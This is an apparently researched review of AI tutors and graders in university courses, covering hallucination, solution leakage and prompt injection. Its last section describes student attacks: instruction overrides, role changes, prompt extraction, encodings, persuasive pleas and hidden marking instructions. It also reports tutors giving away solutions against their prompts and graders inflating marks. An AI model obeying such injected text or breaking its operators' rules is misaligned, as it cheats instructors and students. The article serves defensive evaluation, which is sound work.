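Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor test for a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less reported more errors, while non-native English speakers and people new to chatbots reported fewer. Li suggested introducing such chatbots only after students have first learned a concept, for example when the class is preparing for a test.

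The simplest response is a standing warning, though it doesn't show students which answers are wrong. The Harvard Independent reported that the Duck includes a warning to students that its replies "might not always be accurate". The Colorado assistant had a similar notice, but Liu and colleagues there doubted that it worked, since students may lack the time or ability to check. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the replies themselves. Shorter replies helped learners notice errors of logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

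### The Kanpur trial

Teaching assistants may be able to catch errors that students miss. In *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback*, Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at IIT Kanpur, a large public university in India. The trial involved 185 undergraduates in a graded three-hour lab on C programming. Students whose code failed a test could request help with the lines that were wrong.

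On the first and easier question, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo gave all the help, using either ordinary hints (the default style) or Socratic ones, which ask the student guiding questions. On the second question, human TAs replied. Some worked alone, while others received AI drafts in one of the two styles and could approve, edit, delete or add to them. Students did not know which group they were in, and the team delayed the AI's replies so that their speed would not reveal their source.

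| Question | Source of help | Students | Requests | Solved the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, default style | 23 | 44 | 82.6% |
| 1 | AI, Socratic style | 23 | 49 | 78.2% |
| 1 | Did not ask | 126 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 2 | TA with default AI drafts | 5 | 7 | 40.0% |
| 2 | TA with Socratic AI drafts | 11 | 15 | 36.4% |
| 2 | TA alone | 13 | 17 | 38.4% |
| 2 | Did not ask | 130 | 0 | 56.2% |

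The researchers then marked the feedback by hand. The AI's precision, the share of its feedback that was correct, was 87%, compared with 88% for TAs working alone. The AI hallucinated in ten of its 115 requests (8.7%, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15%). A TA gave feedback that was both wrong and misleading in one of 17 requests (95% interval about 1 to 27%). The trial therefore does not show whether the AI or the TAs misled students more often.

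Students rated hallucinated feedback, which experts had marked as wrong, as highly as correct feedback, according to *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, the team's own summary from the AI Centre for Educational Technologies (AICET). This finding is based on few ratings, since only about ten requests involved a hallucination, but it agrees with the planted-error study.

The TAs did not filter out the errors either. They added their own comments to about 83% of the AI-assisted replies, but none deleted AI text and only one edited it. Experts still judged the AI-assisted replies more accurate and helpful than those from TAs working alone. But the TAs saw only 22 AI drafts, and at the average rate about two of those would have contained a hallucination, so the trial is far too small to show how often TAs let errors through.

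The drafts did not save TAs time, and TAs with Socratic drafts took significantly longer to reply than TAs working alone, perhaps because they had to work out where the AI's questions were leading. Students who got help from TAs working alone finished the second question faster and in fewer attempts, although final scores did not differ significantly between groups. These TAs wrote 13 words on average, compared with the AI's 129, and usually pointed to the next step. They sometimes gave the answer away, so finishing faster may not mean that students learned more. The researchers also suspected two of the TAs working alone of using ChatGPT on their own.

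### Retrieval and instructions to use it

Retrieval works best on facts that the model could not otherwise know, such as this term's deadlines. *SyllabusQA* found it especially important for questions about course logistics. Retrieval can lower accuracy on general knowledge questions. *In RAG We Trust?* found that the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, but about six percentage points fewer with genuine retrieved passages. The comparison is not exact because the two conditions needed different instructions, but the drop came from questions where the search had failed to find the relevant passage.

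Retrieval takes staff time because the course material must be kept current. KAIST, for example, updated its database after every class. Retrieval cannot correct outdated material, and the model can still misread a good source. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that hallucinated at rates of up to 33% even though they looked up documents. Few courses have measured how much retrieval contributes to accuracy. CS50's accuracy figures, for example, do not separate the effect of the lecture captions from the effects of the model and the prompt.

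*EduWild* measured the effect of adding six instructions to the teacher's own prompt at every turn. One of them told the model to base its claims on the available evidence and check its reasoning. The study randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or modified version of ten chatbots. The share of conversations with incorrect content was 10.3% with the original version and 2.1% with the modified one, a difference of 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 14.1). The modified version also had a brief self-introduction and a stored list of the teacher's requirements, so the instruction about evidence may not explain the whole difference. The participants were paid volunteers playing a role, and an LLM marked the conversations. The study is still among the best evidence that an inexpensive change can reduce false answers, and the change takes no staff time once it is running.

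### Answers that cite the lecture and page

Citations let students check an answer. *Alan* (Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name in a first-year C programming course at the University of Toronto. The assistant searches slides, lecture transcripts, lab instructions and other course files, and a GPT-4-class model writes an answer with clickable citations, including timestamps in lecture recordings. Students can also use a search mode to go straight to the course materials. Of 453 students in winter 2025, 251 registered, and the team logged 2,217 queries.

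Students liked the citations. One of the 40 survey respondents was sure that Alan had "the most accurate definitions" of the course's concepts. But the team did not report an error rate, so readers can't check the student's claim.

A citation lets a student catch an invented fact by opening the source and finding that the fact isn't there. Citations help less when an answer subtly misreads its source. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that an answer can link to a valid textbook passage and still misinterpret its conditions. Such mistakes are easy to make. Even the human-written reference answer to the biology syllabus question about replacing a midterm score leaves out the condition about taking both.

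Citations can also make students less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. A course that adds citations should therefore find out how many students open them.

Alan's citations require almost no work from staff, because the software inserts them and updates its index automatically. Instructors can also read the questions and answers, but reading all the logged queries would take 37 hours at one minute each.

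### Refusing when nothing relevant turns up

When a syllabus does not answer a student's question, the assistant should say that the information is missing rather than invent an answer. *SyllabusQA* includes 720 questions of this kind, such as whether a course has prerequisites when the syllabus does not mention any.

Models differ in how well they do this. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that adding retrieved passages improved overall performance but made models less likely to abstain when they should. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* abstained too often. Given only irrelevant passages, it refused to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer unaided. Without passages, it answered correctly that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with irrelevant ones it replied that it did not have enough information. In a course,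 an equally strict assistant might refuse to explain recursion because the search had returned a page about office hours. One compromise is to require a source for dates and rules but let the model explain general concepts from its training.

An assistant that refuses to answer when its search finds nothing relevant can still answer from a passage that is relevant but outdated. *EduGuard* adds an automatic check on whether the retrieved text supports the answer's claims, but this check cannot always determine, without running the code, whether an explanation of a program is correct.

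Refusals take no staff time until students bring the unanswered questions to a person. *Marcel* (2025), which describes a chatbot for university applicants, reports that frequent refusals made the chatbot less useful but showed where the university's web pages were unclear or incomplete. The trial had only 27 users and did not measure how many errors the refusals prevented.

### Staff checks before and after the answer appears

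CS50's staff can correct the Duck's forum answers after they appear. A teaching assistant who knows that a deadline has moved can catch an error that citations and refusals would not prevent. But a student may act on the answer before anyone corrects it. At two minutes each, the Duck's 180 forum answers in autumn 2023 would have taken six hours to check. The private chat gets far too many questions for staff to check, and the Harvard team called manual review time-consuming and not scalable. The team published how many answers staff endorsed, but not how many errors they corrected.

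Reviewing drafts before students see them can keep wrong answers from reaching them, if the reviewer notices the mistake. Auckland's forum works this way, and so does Dodona, the learning platform in Van Mullem and colleagues' study of Python questions. On Dodona, a model drafts the reply and an educator edits it before sending. Students in that course asked 1,140 questions online in one semester, so reviewing each draft for three minutes would take 57 hours. Staff would have to answer those questions anyway, but Kanpur's results suggest that checking a draft is not always quicker than writing a short reply. The effect of review on accuracy is still unknown, and Van Mullem and colleagues left it to future research.

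*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi. Seventeen expert tutors supervised an AI that chatted with pupils aged 13 to 15 in British schools. The tutors had to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves. They approved 74.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered the other 926, most often to adjust the pace. A later review of the altered drafts found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts.

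The tutors did edit the drafts, unlike most of Kanpur's TAs. They were experienced, and the AI had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, so it had less to make up. But the reviewers looked for errors in the messages that tutors had changed, so their count would miss any mistake that a tutor approved. A course that relies on edited drafts could test its own reviewers by planting a few known errors, as Li and colleagues did with learners, and counting how many they catch before the drafts are sent.

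## Why do assistants give away solutions they were told to withhold?

An assistant can also fail by giving a correct answer. Suppose a student asks how to begin a homework problem, and the assistant replies with a working program that needs only a new variable name, even though its system prompt prohibits providing such code. Students sometimes try to trick an assistant into doing this, but an ordinary question is often enough.

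In spring 2025, a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University used a GPT-4o tutor with a system prompt telling it to act as a Socratic mentor. The tutor had no copy of the solutions. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* classified the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations and found that 55 (14.5%) gave the solution. Only five of those 55 replies went to students who had asked for it. Most of the others went to students who wanted their code checked, had pasted in some output or did not know what to do next.

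Five of 11 outright requests for a solution got one, compared with 50 of the 368 other messages (14%). But such requests made up only 3.5% of the 142,526 messages students sent during the course. The overall rate of 14.5% is probably a little high, because students tend to stop once they receive a solution, which makes it the last reply. Similar questions sometimes got a solution in one conversation and a hint in another, so some of the leakage may come from randomness in how a model chooses its words.

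### Instruction dilution

Liu and colleagues at Harvard attribute this failure to instruction dilution, in which the model does not follow all the rules in a long and complex system prompt. The Duck's system prompts were nearly 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. Despite an explicit rule against code solutions, the Duck often produced examples that a student could turn into a complete solution with minor changes.

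*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested more generally how well models follow many rules at once. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, including an exact first word, a ban on exclamation marks and lists of words to use or avoid. A program checked every rule. At 80 rules, the share of essays that satisfied all of them had fallen to zero for all five models.

A model can fail this test while obeying most of its rules. If it followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all of ten rules in 60% of its essays (0.95¹⁰), but all of 80 rules in less than 2% (0.95⁸⁰). A model given a long list is therefore very likely to break at least one rule, but this calculation doesn't show which. That matters for CS50, which can tolerate its Duck failing to sound like a duck but not giving away solutions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) adds that in earlier studies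 the tasks often became harder as the number of instructions grew, which makes the effects of difficulty and number hard to separate.

Prompt length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) describes a programming assistant whose main prompt was roughly 200 words long. The prompt contained four different instructions not to write code, and the software added a fifth to the student's own question. The replies still sometimes contained code. The team concluded that its models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, were strongly biased towards giving complete solutions.

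*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) traces this bias to training. It says AI companies instruct the people who write example replies to make them as complete as possible in as few turns as possible. A tutor's hint is deliberately incomplete and usually requires another turn. Training and prompt length could both contribute, since a model given a long prompt may first break the rules that go against its training. The Harvard team could have separated the two causes by testing the same rule in a much shorter prompt, but it did not report doing so.

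### Code blocks in 10 million messages

To see how often the Duck produced code, the Harvard team searched about 10 million messages for code blocks, the formatted passages in which chatbots display code. About 2.1 million replies (22%) contained one, as did roughly 635,000 of 1.3 million conversations (48%). The Duck also introduced an example with "here's an" or similar words 1.9 million times, and the team found that a "basic example" was often a full answer to the student's question.

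Code blocks are easy to count automatically, but they do not prove that the Duck gave away a solution. A block might hold the student's own code, a command for running a program or a loop unrelated to the homework. The rule that Malan and colleagues quote forbids only "full answers", so it permits a short illustration. The Harvard team did not report how many of the 2.1 million replies solved a homework problem.

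The count also excludes solutions given in plain words. For example, "Change the 9 in line 12 to a 10" contains no code block but leaves the student nothing to work out. The true share of replies that gave too much away could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) proposes a broader definition of a leak, which includes giving the decisive calculation or a hint so narrow that the student no longer works out the key step. Whether a reply is a leak also depends on what the instructor has allowed. The same ten lines of code could break the rules before a deadline and be a proper worked solution after it, so searching for code blocks cannot distinguish the two.

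Replies contained code more often after CS50 replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o. The share of replies with a code block rose from 20% to 25%, and the share of conversations with one rose from 44% to 56%. These differences cannot be due to chance, given 6.5 million messages from the GPT-4 period and 3.2 million from the GPT-4o period.

But the comparison is before-and-after, so the model may not have been the only change. The two sets of messages came from different months, when different students may have been working on different assignments. If more of the later students asked how to write a loop, the share of replies with code would have risen under either model. In an experiment, the team would have sent the same questions and system prompt to both models.

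The team blamed the new model, and may well be right. Software developers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Courses that rent a model from a company risk regressions because a prompt that works with one version may not work with the next. CS50 had no routine test that could have caught the change before students saw it.

### Two prompts and 29 teaching fellows

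In summer 2024 the Harvard team tried out a platform for such tests. It shows a teaching fellow (CS50's name for a TA) a student question with two replies, and the fellow picks the reply that teaches better or marks that there is no difference. The first test used 50 questions that students had sent the Duck over the previous year.

The team compared the Duck's existing system prompt, V0, with V1, which added instructions to ask leading questions. Under V1, when a student asked about their own code, the model was supposed to offer encouragement and hints but "not diagnose errors or provide future steps." In 1,309 comparisons, 29 fellows chose V0 about 43% of the time and V1 about 47%.

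This near-tie hid a disagreement between the 18 fellows who had worked on the course for at least two semesters and the other 11. The 18 made 801 of the comparisons. The last two columns give estimates of the smaller group's preferences, based on the paper's results for everyone and for the 18. These estimates assume that both groups judged the same mix of questions, and rounding could put them off by about two points. The remaining judgments were "no difference".

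| Type of question | Questions | All: V0 | All: V1 | Experienced: V0 | Experienced: V1 | Newer: V0 | Newer: V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 15 | 41% | 54% | 38% | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| Debugging | 15 | 53% | 46% | 46% | 52% | 64% | 37% |
| Error messages | 10 | 46% | 47% | 40% | 53% | 55% | 38% |
| Introductory coding | 5 | 33% | 46% | 35% | 45% | 30% | 48% |
| Computer science concepts | 5 | 26% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 21% | 22% |

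The two groups differed most on debugging and error messages, where a direct reply brings a stuck student quick relief. The 18 experienced fellows had taught CS50 before and after the Duck was introduced, so they had seen students find their own bugs without it. One fellow who preferred V1 wrote that understanding and translating error messages is an important habit, and that V0 did this for the student. Many of the newer fellows had probably been students recently. A fellow who preferred V0 thought its more considerate reply could help "during points of stress".

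The format of the test also favoured V0. A leading question is useful only if the conversation continues, and the fellows saw only the first reply. One fellow refused to choose V1 for this reason. The newer group had only 11 people, so two or three with strong views could have shifted its figures considerably. Neither group's preferences establish which version teaches students more.

Students do not agree on the right amount of help either. In *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (Denny, MacNeil and colleagues, 2024), students at Auckland said they wanted guidance through the steps, not finished solutions. But when Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to four assistants in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, the lowest ratings went to a Socratic assistant that could see both the problem and the student's code.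 Students who used it felt less supported in completing their tasks. Perhaps students find it especially frustrating when an assistant that already has everything it needs to answer replies with a question.

Fellows' time is limited, so the Harvard team also had GPT-4 judge the 50 pairs, starting from the question "Which response is from the better tutor?" The team ran GPT-4 ten times on each pair and took the most frequent verdict. It chose V1 in 25.5 cases and V0 in 15, with ties split between the options. Its verdicts were fairly consistent, with at least eight of the ten runs agreeing for 44 of the questions.

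The judge's verdicts were consistent with people's 82% of the time. This measure is generous because the team appears to have counted a match with any of three human verdicts: the developers' choice, the most popular choice among all fellows, or the most popular choice among experienced ones. When these differed, more than one verdict counted as correct. The judge could still be useful for screening a new prompt on hundreds of questions if people review the close calls.

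### Examples in place of more rules

After V1's mixed reception, the team concluded that rules alone would not produce a good tutor. A rule such as "give hints" does not specify what counts as a hint, and the Duck's hints were often detailed lists of next steps. So the next two versions relied on examples.

V2 built on V1's prompt and added four sample exchanges between a student and a tutor. The application has to send these examples with every question, so adding many more would be expensive and could worsen the dilution. V3 did not need examples in its prompt because it used fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini five times over on a set of 50 sample conversations. In some, the tutor tactfully declined to write code, and in others it guided a student towards finding a bug or explained a concept.

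In autumn 2024, 72 fellows at Harvard and Yale held whole conversations with two randomly chosen versions at a time and picked the better one. V0 and V2 also ran on GPT-4o mini for this test, so a difference in underlying models could not explain the results. Across 480 comparisons, fellows preferred V2 and V3 to V0 about 60% of the time.

If the platform drew the three possible pairings equally often, each pairing had about 160 comparisons, and the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 52 to 67%, so the improvement is probably real but modest. The team also converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points (400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4)). V0 ranked clearly last. V3 was slightly ahead of V2, but their intervals overlapped.

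V2's success is hard to explain by dilution alone, since the fellows preferred it to V0 even though its prompt was presumably longer. The content of the extra text seems to matter as well as its length. But the fellows were judging how well each version taught, and the team did not count how often V2 or V3 gave away a solution. Some fellows found V3 too eager to give complete answers. CS50's documentation lists no later paper on the Duck, so the only published code-block rates predate the repair.

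### Checking each reply for code

CodeHelp's developers assumed that the model would sometimes ignore the prompt, so they had the software check its replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two replies to each question, and the software kept the one that scored better. The scores depended on whether a reply contained a code block or any term on the instructor's list of terms to avoid, such as Python's `sum()` in a course where students were supposed to write the loop themselves. In spring 2023, 49 of the 52 students who completed a first-year course at Illinois Wesleyan University used the assistant at least once.

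If that reply still contained a code block, the software had another model, text-davinci-003, rewrite it without code. Deleting the block could leave sentences about code the student could no longer see. The second model removed the code in nearly all cases, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo could not do so reliably. Rewriting a finished reply is a narrower task than explaining, encouraging and withholding at once. CodeHelp did not allow follow-up questions, because Liffiton and colleagues expected the model to stray further with each turn.

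Published examples show that a check for code can miss solutions given in prose. One student pasted in an exercise about printing a word's letters in reverse order, and CodeHelp described the method entirely in prose. But it told the student to count down from 11 for "Hello World". Following that exactly would cause an error, because Python counts from zero and the last letter is at position 10. In Denny and colleagues' trial at Auckland, where CodeHelp ran on GPT-4, a reply about a faulty loop contained no code block but gave the complete fix, telling students to start the inner loop from `i + 1` instead of `i`.

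*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a stricter system for two data structures courses at the University of Washington Bothell. It ranks help on eight levels, from encouragement to a full solution. Before each reply, ordinary software sets the highest level allowed, based on the student's record and not what the student has typed. A program then removes solution code, and a second model checks risky drafts against the limit and can send them back for revision.

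Pisan tested the system on scripted students, with about two dozen messages per run. At first, the checks sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests for revision, partly because some limits were too low for a useful debugging hint. Another cause was an instruction to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, which led the model to invent citations when the search found nothing relevant. After the team fixed these faults, the tutor still named the exact bug in prose, so Pisan tightened the instructions again. In the final run, no honest request triggered a revision and no reply exceeded its limit. However, a perfect result on 24 messages is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%, and real students will ask questions that were not in the scripts.

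### Newer models and study modes

A stronger model is not necessarily better at withholding answers. *FairTutor* (2026) compared ways of answering 50 tutoring questions and found that a low-cost model gave away the answer in seven cases. The premium model scored 4.874 out of 5 overall but also gave away some answers. A system that chose between models and had a critic revise the drafts gave away three. Models at a similar level also differ. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as programming teachers, and its judges found that Gemini gave fewer immediate solutions.

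In 2025 the large AI companies began offering built-in study modes. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, which use questions and short steps instead of full answers, and notes that nobody had yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classes. Perczel and colleagues held dozens of conversations with these two modes and Claude's Learning Mode, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They reported that the modes still gave away answers. The test was informal and did not measure how often this happened. Two of the three testers work for Polygence, a company that sells tutoring, and their paper presents a competing model.

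*Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) describes a Claude-based tutor built for a data course at the London School of Economics in winter 2025/26. The tutor followed the teaching calendar, so that it would hold back techniques the class had not yet covered. Of 103 students, 47 shared at least one of their conversations. In these early results, the tutor often asked questions when it should and gave direct guidance when the student needed it. But in one exchange it supplied a justification for the student's choices that the student had not asked for and was supposed to write, an error no code check would have caught.

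Since these behaviors vary from model to model, a course needs to test again whenever it switches models. It can run a saved set of ordinary questions through the old and new versions and have someone count the replies that give too much away. One of Pisan's test runs, including the automated marking, cost less than a dollar.

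## How exposed are course assistants to prompt injection, and which defences work?

Most students who got a solution from Arizona State's tutor had asked an ordinary question. Other students try to get around an assistant's rules, and a prompt that handles honest questions can still fail against text written to defeat it. Filters catch some of these attacks but can slow responses and block honest questions. It is more dependable to give the assistant no access to anything students must not obtain.

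### Why a model cannot separate instructions from other text

Web developers have known about a similar weakness, SQL injection, since the 1990s. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a command written in the database language SQL, the visitor could add commands of their own. Developers solved the problem by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

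In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritise the operator's instructions makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not create an enforced boundary between those instructions and the rest of the text. David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and advises them to reduce the damage it can do.

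The attacker in a course is usually an enrolled student with a valid login who is working to a deadline, rather than an outsider, as in most business software. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, assumes an attacker of this kind, who can type into the chat but cannot see the system prompt or the model's inner workings. Such a student has little technical skill but can rephrase a failed attempt or copy a message that worked for a classmate.

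This kind of attack is direct injection, because the student types the text to the assistant. Indirect injection hides the text in something the assistant reads, such as an uploaded file, and the user may not know it is there. If a forum bot looks up earlier posts before it answers, one student could plant instructions in a post, and the bot might follow them weeks later when replying to someone else.

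Some writers call direct injection "jailbreaking". *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (2025) quotes Cornell University guidance that uses the word and warns that students could easily get homework answers this way. Others distinguish the two terms. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health care, uses "jailbreaking" only for bypassing a model's safeguards with role-play, hypothetical questions or unusual phrasing. Studies of tutors usually also count those techniques as prompt injection.

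### What an attacker could gain

The possible harm depends on what the assistant can access, and is greatest when it can act in the LMS, for example by changing a mark, extending a deadline or sending a message. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the model also controls every tool it can use. Few courses may be exposed to this so far. *Higher Ed’s AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company that owns Canvas, a widely used LMS, analysed which external tools universities connect to it and found no AI tool in the top 100. But that ranking measures popularity, and a rarely used tool can still have broad permissions.

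Other students' personal data come next, since nobody can undo a leak. An assistant can reveal only data that it can read, so one that sees only a single student's conversation and the lecture notes cannot leak other students' data. Grades rank third, because although a manipulated grade is unfair to classmates, staff can correct it if they notice.

Solutions rank fourth, although they are what students most often want. A student who extracts one mainly harms their own learning, and could probably have got it from a general chatbot. The system prompt matters least, and KAIST's team published theirs. A leaked prompt does little harm if it contains no answers or passwords, although it may help a student plan the next injection attempt. An attacker could also flood the assistant with long messages to run up the course's bill.

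Zahid and Kumar (2026), in *Securing educational LLMs*, scored fifty kinds of attack on educational LLMs with DREAD, a standard method for rating security risks. They rated direct injection, adversarial prompts, multi-step jailbreaks and token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words, as critical. A student could attempt any of these through an ordinary chat box.

### What students have tried

The largest record of students attacking an LLM in a real course comes from National Taiwan University, where the LLM was a grader. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course on generative AI with 1,028 students in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo marked six of the ten assignments. Students ran the grader themselves, up to about 80 times per assignment, and handed in whichever result they liked best.

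Of the 838 students who agreed to share their survey answers, 47% said they had tried to manipulate the grader. On one essay assignment the share was 44%. Some submissions were rerun 20 times each. One that contained only a request for full marks averaged 8.5 out of 10. Another, a normal essay with added marking rules, received 94 out of 10 every time.

The 47% is a poor guide to other courses. The instructors had not banned manipulation, because they thought it was worth covering in a class on generative AI. Students also had the full marking prompt and dozens of free attempts. Even within the course, 51% of students in electrical engineering and computer science had tried it, compared with 27% in liberal arts. But the experiment shows that students could easily find a working attack on GPT-4 Turbo once they had a reason to look.

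The marking prompt already included an instruction to ignore any changes to the criteria. After the essay assignment, the team strengthened its prompts using the attacks it had collected, but on the last assignment, students reported that the grader was still easy to fool.

Detecting the attacks afterwards was easier. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 each essay with its original marking and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the result. This check flagged about 44% of students, the same share as had admitted trying, though not necessarily the same students. The students did not know about the check, so they had not tried to fool it. The team left the marks unchanged for that reason, and expected that students who knew the check's prompt would learn to manipulate both the marking and the check.

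Students have less to gain from manipulating a tutor than from manipulating a grader, but they test tutors' limits too. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, studied logs from PeteChat, a course assistant at Purdue University, in an undergraduate Python course in autumn 2025. PeteChat had no guardrails at the time. Boundary testing, meaning attempts to probe the system or its limits, made up 13.4% of 142 student messages and 22% of the 50 messages about debugging homework. Another 7% of all messages asked directly for an answer.

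These messages came from only 31 conversations, so one or two persistent students could have raised the figures considerably. The category also includes messages sent out of curiosity about what the system would do. PeteChat's logs are therefore evidence that students test an assistant's limits, but not of how many would attempt a real attack.

*SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a tutor built for introductory computer science at Ashoka University in India. The tutor makes students describe their own attempt before it helps and reflect on the answer afterwards. Some students tried to avoid the reflection step or reworded requests that the tutor had to refuse, but the paper gives no numbers.

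The Ashoka team also attacked its own system in controlled tests and found minor weaknesses in retrieval and in its handling of conversation context. Both add text to the prompt beyond the student's latest message, so a filter that checks only that message would miss a poisoned document or an instruction the student planted several turns earlier.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro et al., 2026) mentions recent cases in which researchers hid instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable peer reviews from AI. A student could do the same in an essay. Successful attacks in courses may be more common than published reports suggest, since a student who tricks an assistant into giving a solution has little reason to tell anyone.

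### Persuasion works without any technical trick

Maiorano sorts direct attacks into six families. A student can tell the model to ignore its instructions, give it a new role, ask for the solution in a format that a filter may not recognise, build up to the request over several turns, try to extract the system prompt, or disguise the request with an encoding. Most of these attacks leave traces that software can look for, but a well-argued plea does not, because it reads like any other message from a student.

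Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested pleas for the answer on 240 school-level maths problems. Each tutor's prompt contained the correct answer and an instruction to withhold it. The most successful approach was to invent a reason why revealing the answer would help the student learn. This worked in 74% of conversations on average across several small open models. Emotional pressure was the least successful approach, at 47%.

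The researchers had trouble building a simulated student that cheated well. When they only told a model to extract the answer, it often followed the tutor's hints and solved the problem itself. This happened in 75% of its conversations when the tutor was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They therefore fine-tuned a model on examples of attacks, and it got the answer from Qwen2.5-32B in 70% of conversations.

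Two defences worked well against it. In one, a second model checked each reply for the answer before the student saw it, and a third rewrote any reply that failed. This reduced Qwen2.5-32B's leaks from 70% to 4%. In the other, the tutor had to reason about how to teach the problem before replying, which reduced them to 3%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 82% to 61% with the check and to 38% with the reasoning step.

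These results may not carry over to programming homework. Software can search a reply for the final number of a maths problem, but a reply can reveal the key idea of a program in many ways. When Zhao and colleagues tested coding tasks, the reasoning step only reduced leaks from 88% to 41%. GPT-5 withheld direct answers far more reliably than the open models, though some of its hints gave too much away. A course that uses a strong model may therefore need less protection than most of these figures suggest.

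### Graders since GPT-4 Turbo

Tests of automatic graders also show large differences between models. Wanjura and colleagues ran about 40,000 grading trials on student essays and research papers. Some submissions contained a hidden instruction to award full marks. The instruction raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but by nearly 20 points with GPT-4o mini, the model behind the KAIST and Trinity assistants.

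*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) found much greater exposure. The researchers tested five models as graders on student answers to 30 questions, and an attack raised the score 56.9% of the time on average. Two of the models were small open ones, and one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a higher score every time they used an attack written by hand. They also counted any rise as a success, however small, so part of the 56.9% may be random variation between two markings of the same answer.

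Another, less familiar attack put dozens of invented marking examples in the submission, with full marks for every answer, good or bad, instead of giving the model an order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all the other attacks, but this one raised the scores it gave in 40% of cases, even with a warning in its prompt. Resistance to well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

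Detectors, too, can do well on one type of attack and badly on another. OSS-Guard caught 96% of the hand-written attacks but only 3% of those that used invented marking examples. PIGuard caught 94% and 78% respectively. A university that tested only hand-written attacks would have rated the two about equally.

*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a grader for computational notebooks, which combine code, plots and written analysis. The team at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar used it in a machine learning course with 24 students. To test whether it could be manipulated, they wrote three weak answers and altered each with six techniques, making 21 notebooks including the originals. None of the techniques raised GPT-4.1's mean score on any question. With GPT-4.1 mini, every technique raised the score on one question, by an average of one point out of ten.

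The grader removed invisible characters from submissions, replaced any text that imitated its own markers, and forced every score into the permitted range. The last step would have prevented the score of 94 out of 10 in Taiwan. Both models had these protections, so GPT-4.1's better result must come from the model itself. Hajizada and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 without the protections, so they cannot say whether it needed them. The 21 notebooks were also synthetic and covered only six techniques, fewer than a class of real students would have tried.

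### CS50's two-stage check

CS50.ai, the application behind the Duck, checks every student request for attacks before it answers, using a two-stage process described by Liu and colleagues at Harvard. Software first looks for unusual patterns of characters other than letters and digits. If it finds any, CS50.ai asks GPT-4, in a separate call, whether the request is normal input or prompt injection. If GPT-4 confirms an attack, CS50.ai immediately ends the student's session.

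The design saves money because most questions never need the second call. It should also block few legitimate questions, since both stages must flag a question before it is blocked, but this requirement lets more attacks through. Liu and colleagues don't report the guard's bypass rate or false positive rate, so the rates in this example are invented. If the character check flags 40% of attacks and 10% of legitimate questions, and GPT-4 then confirms 90% of the flagged attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged legitimate questions, the guard stops 36% of attacks (0.4 × 0.9) and blocks 0.2% of legitimate questions (0.1 × 0.02).

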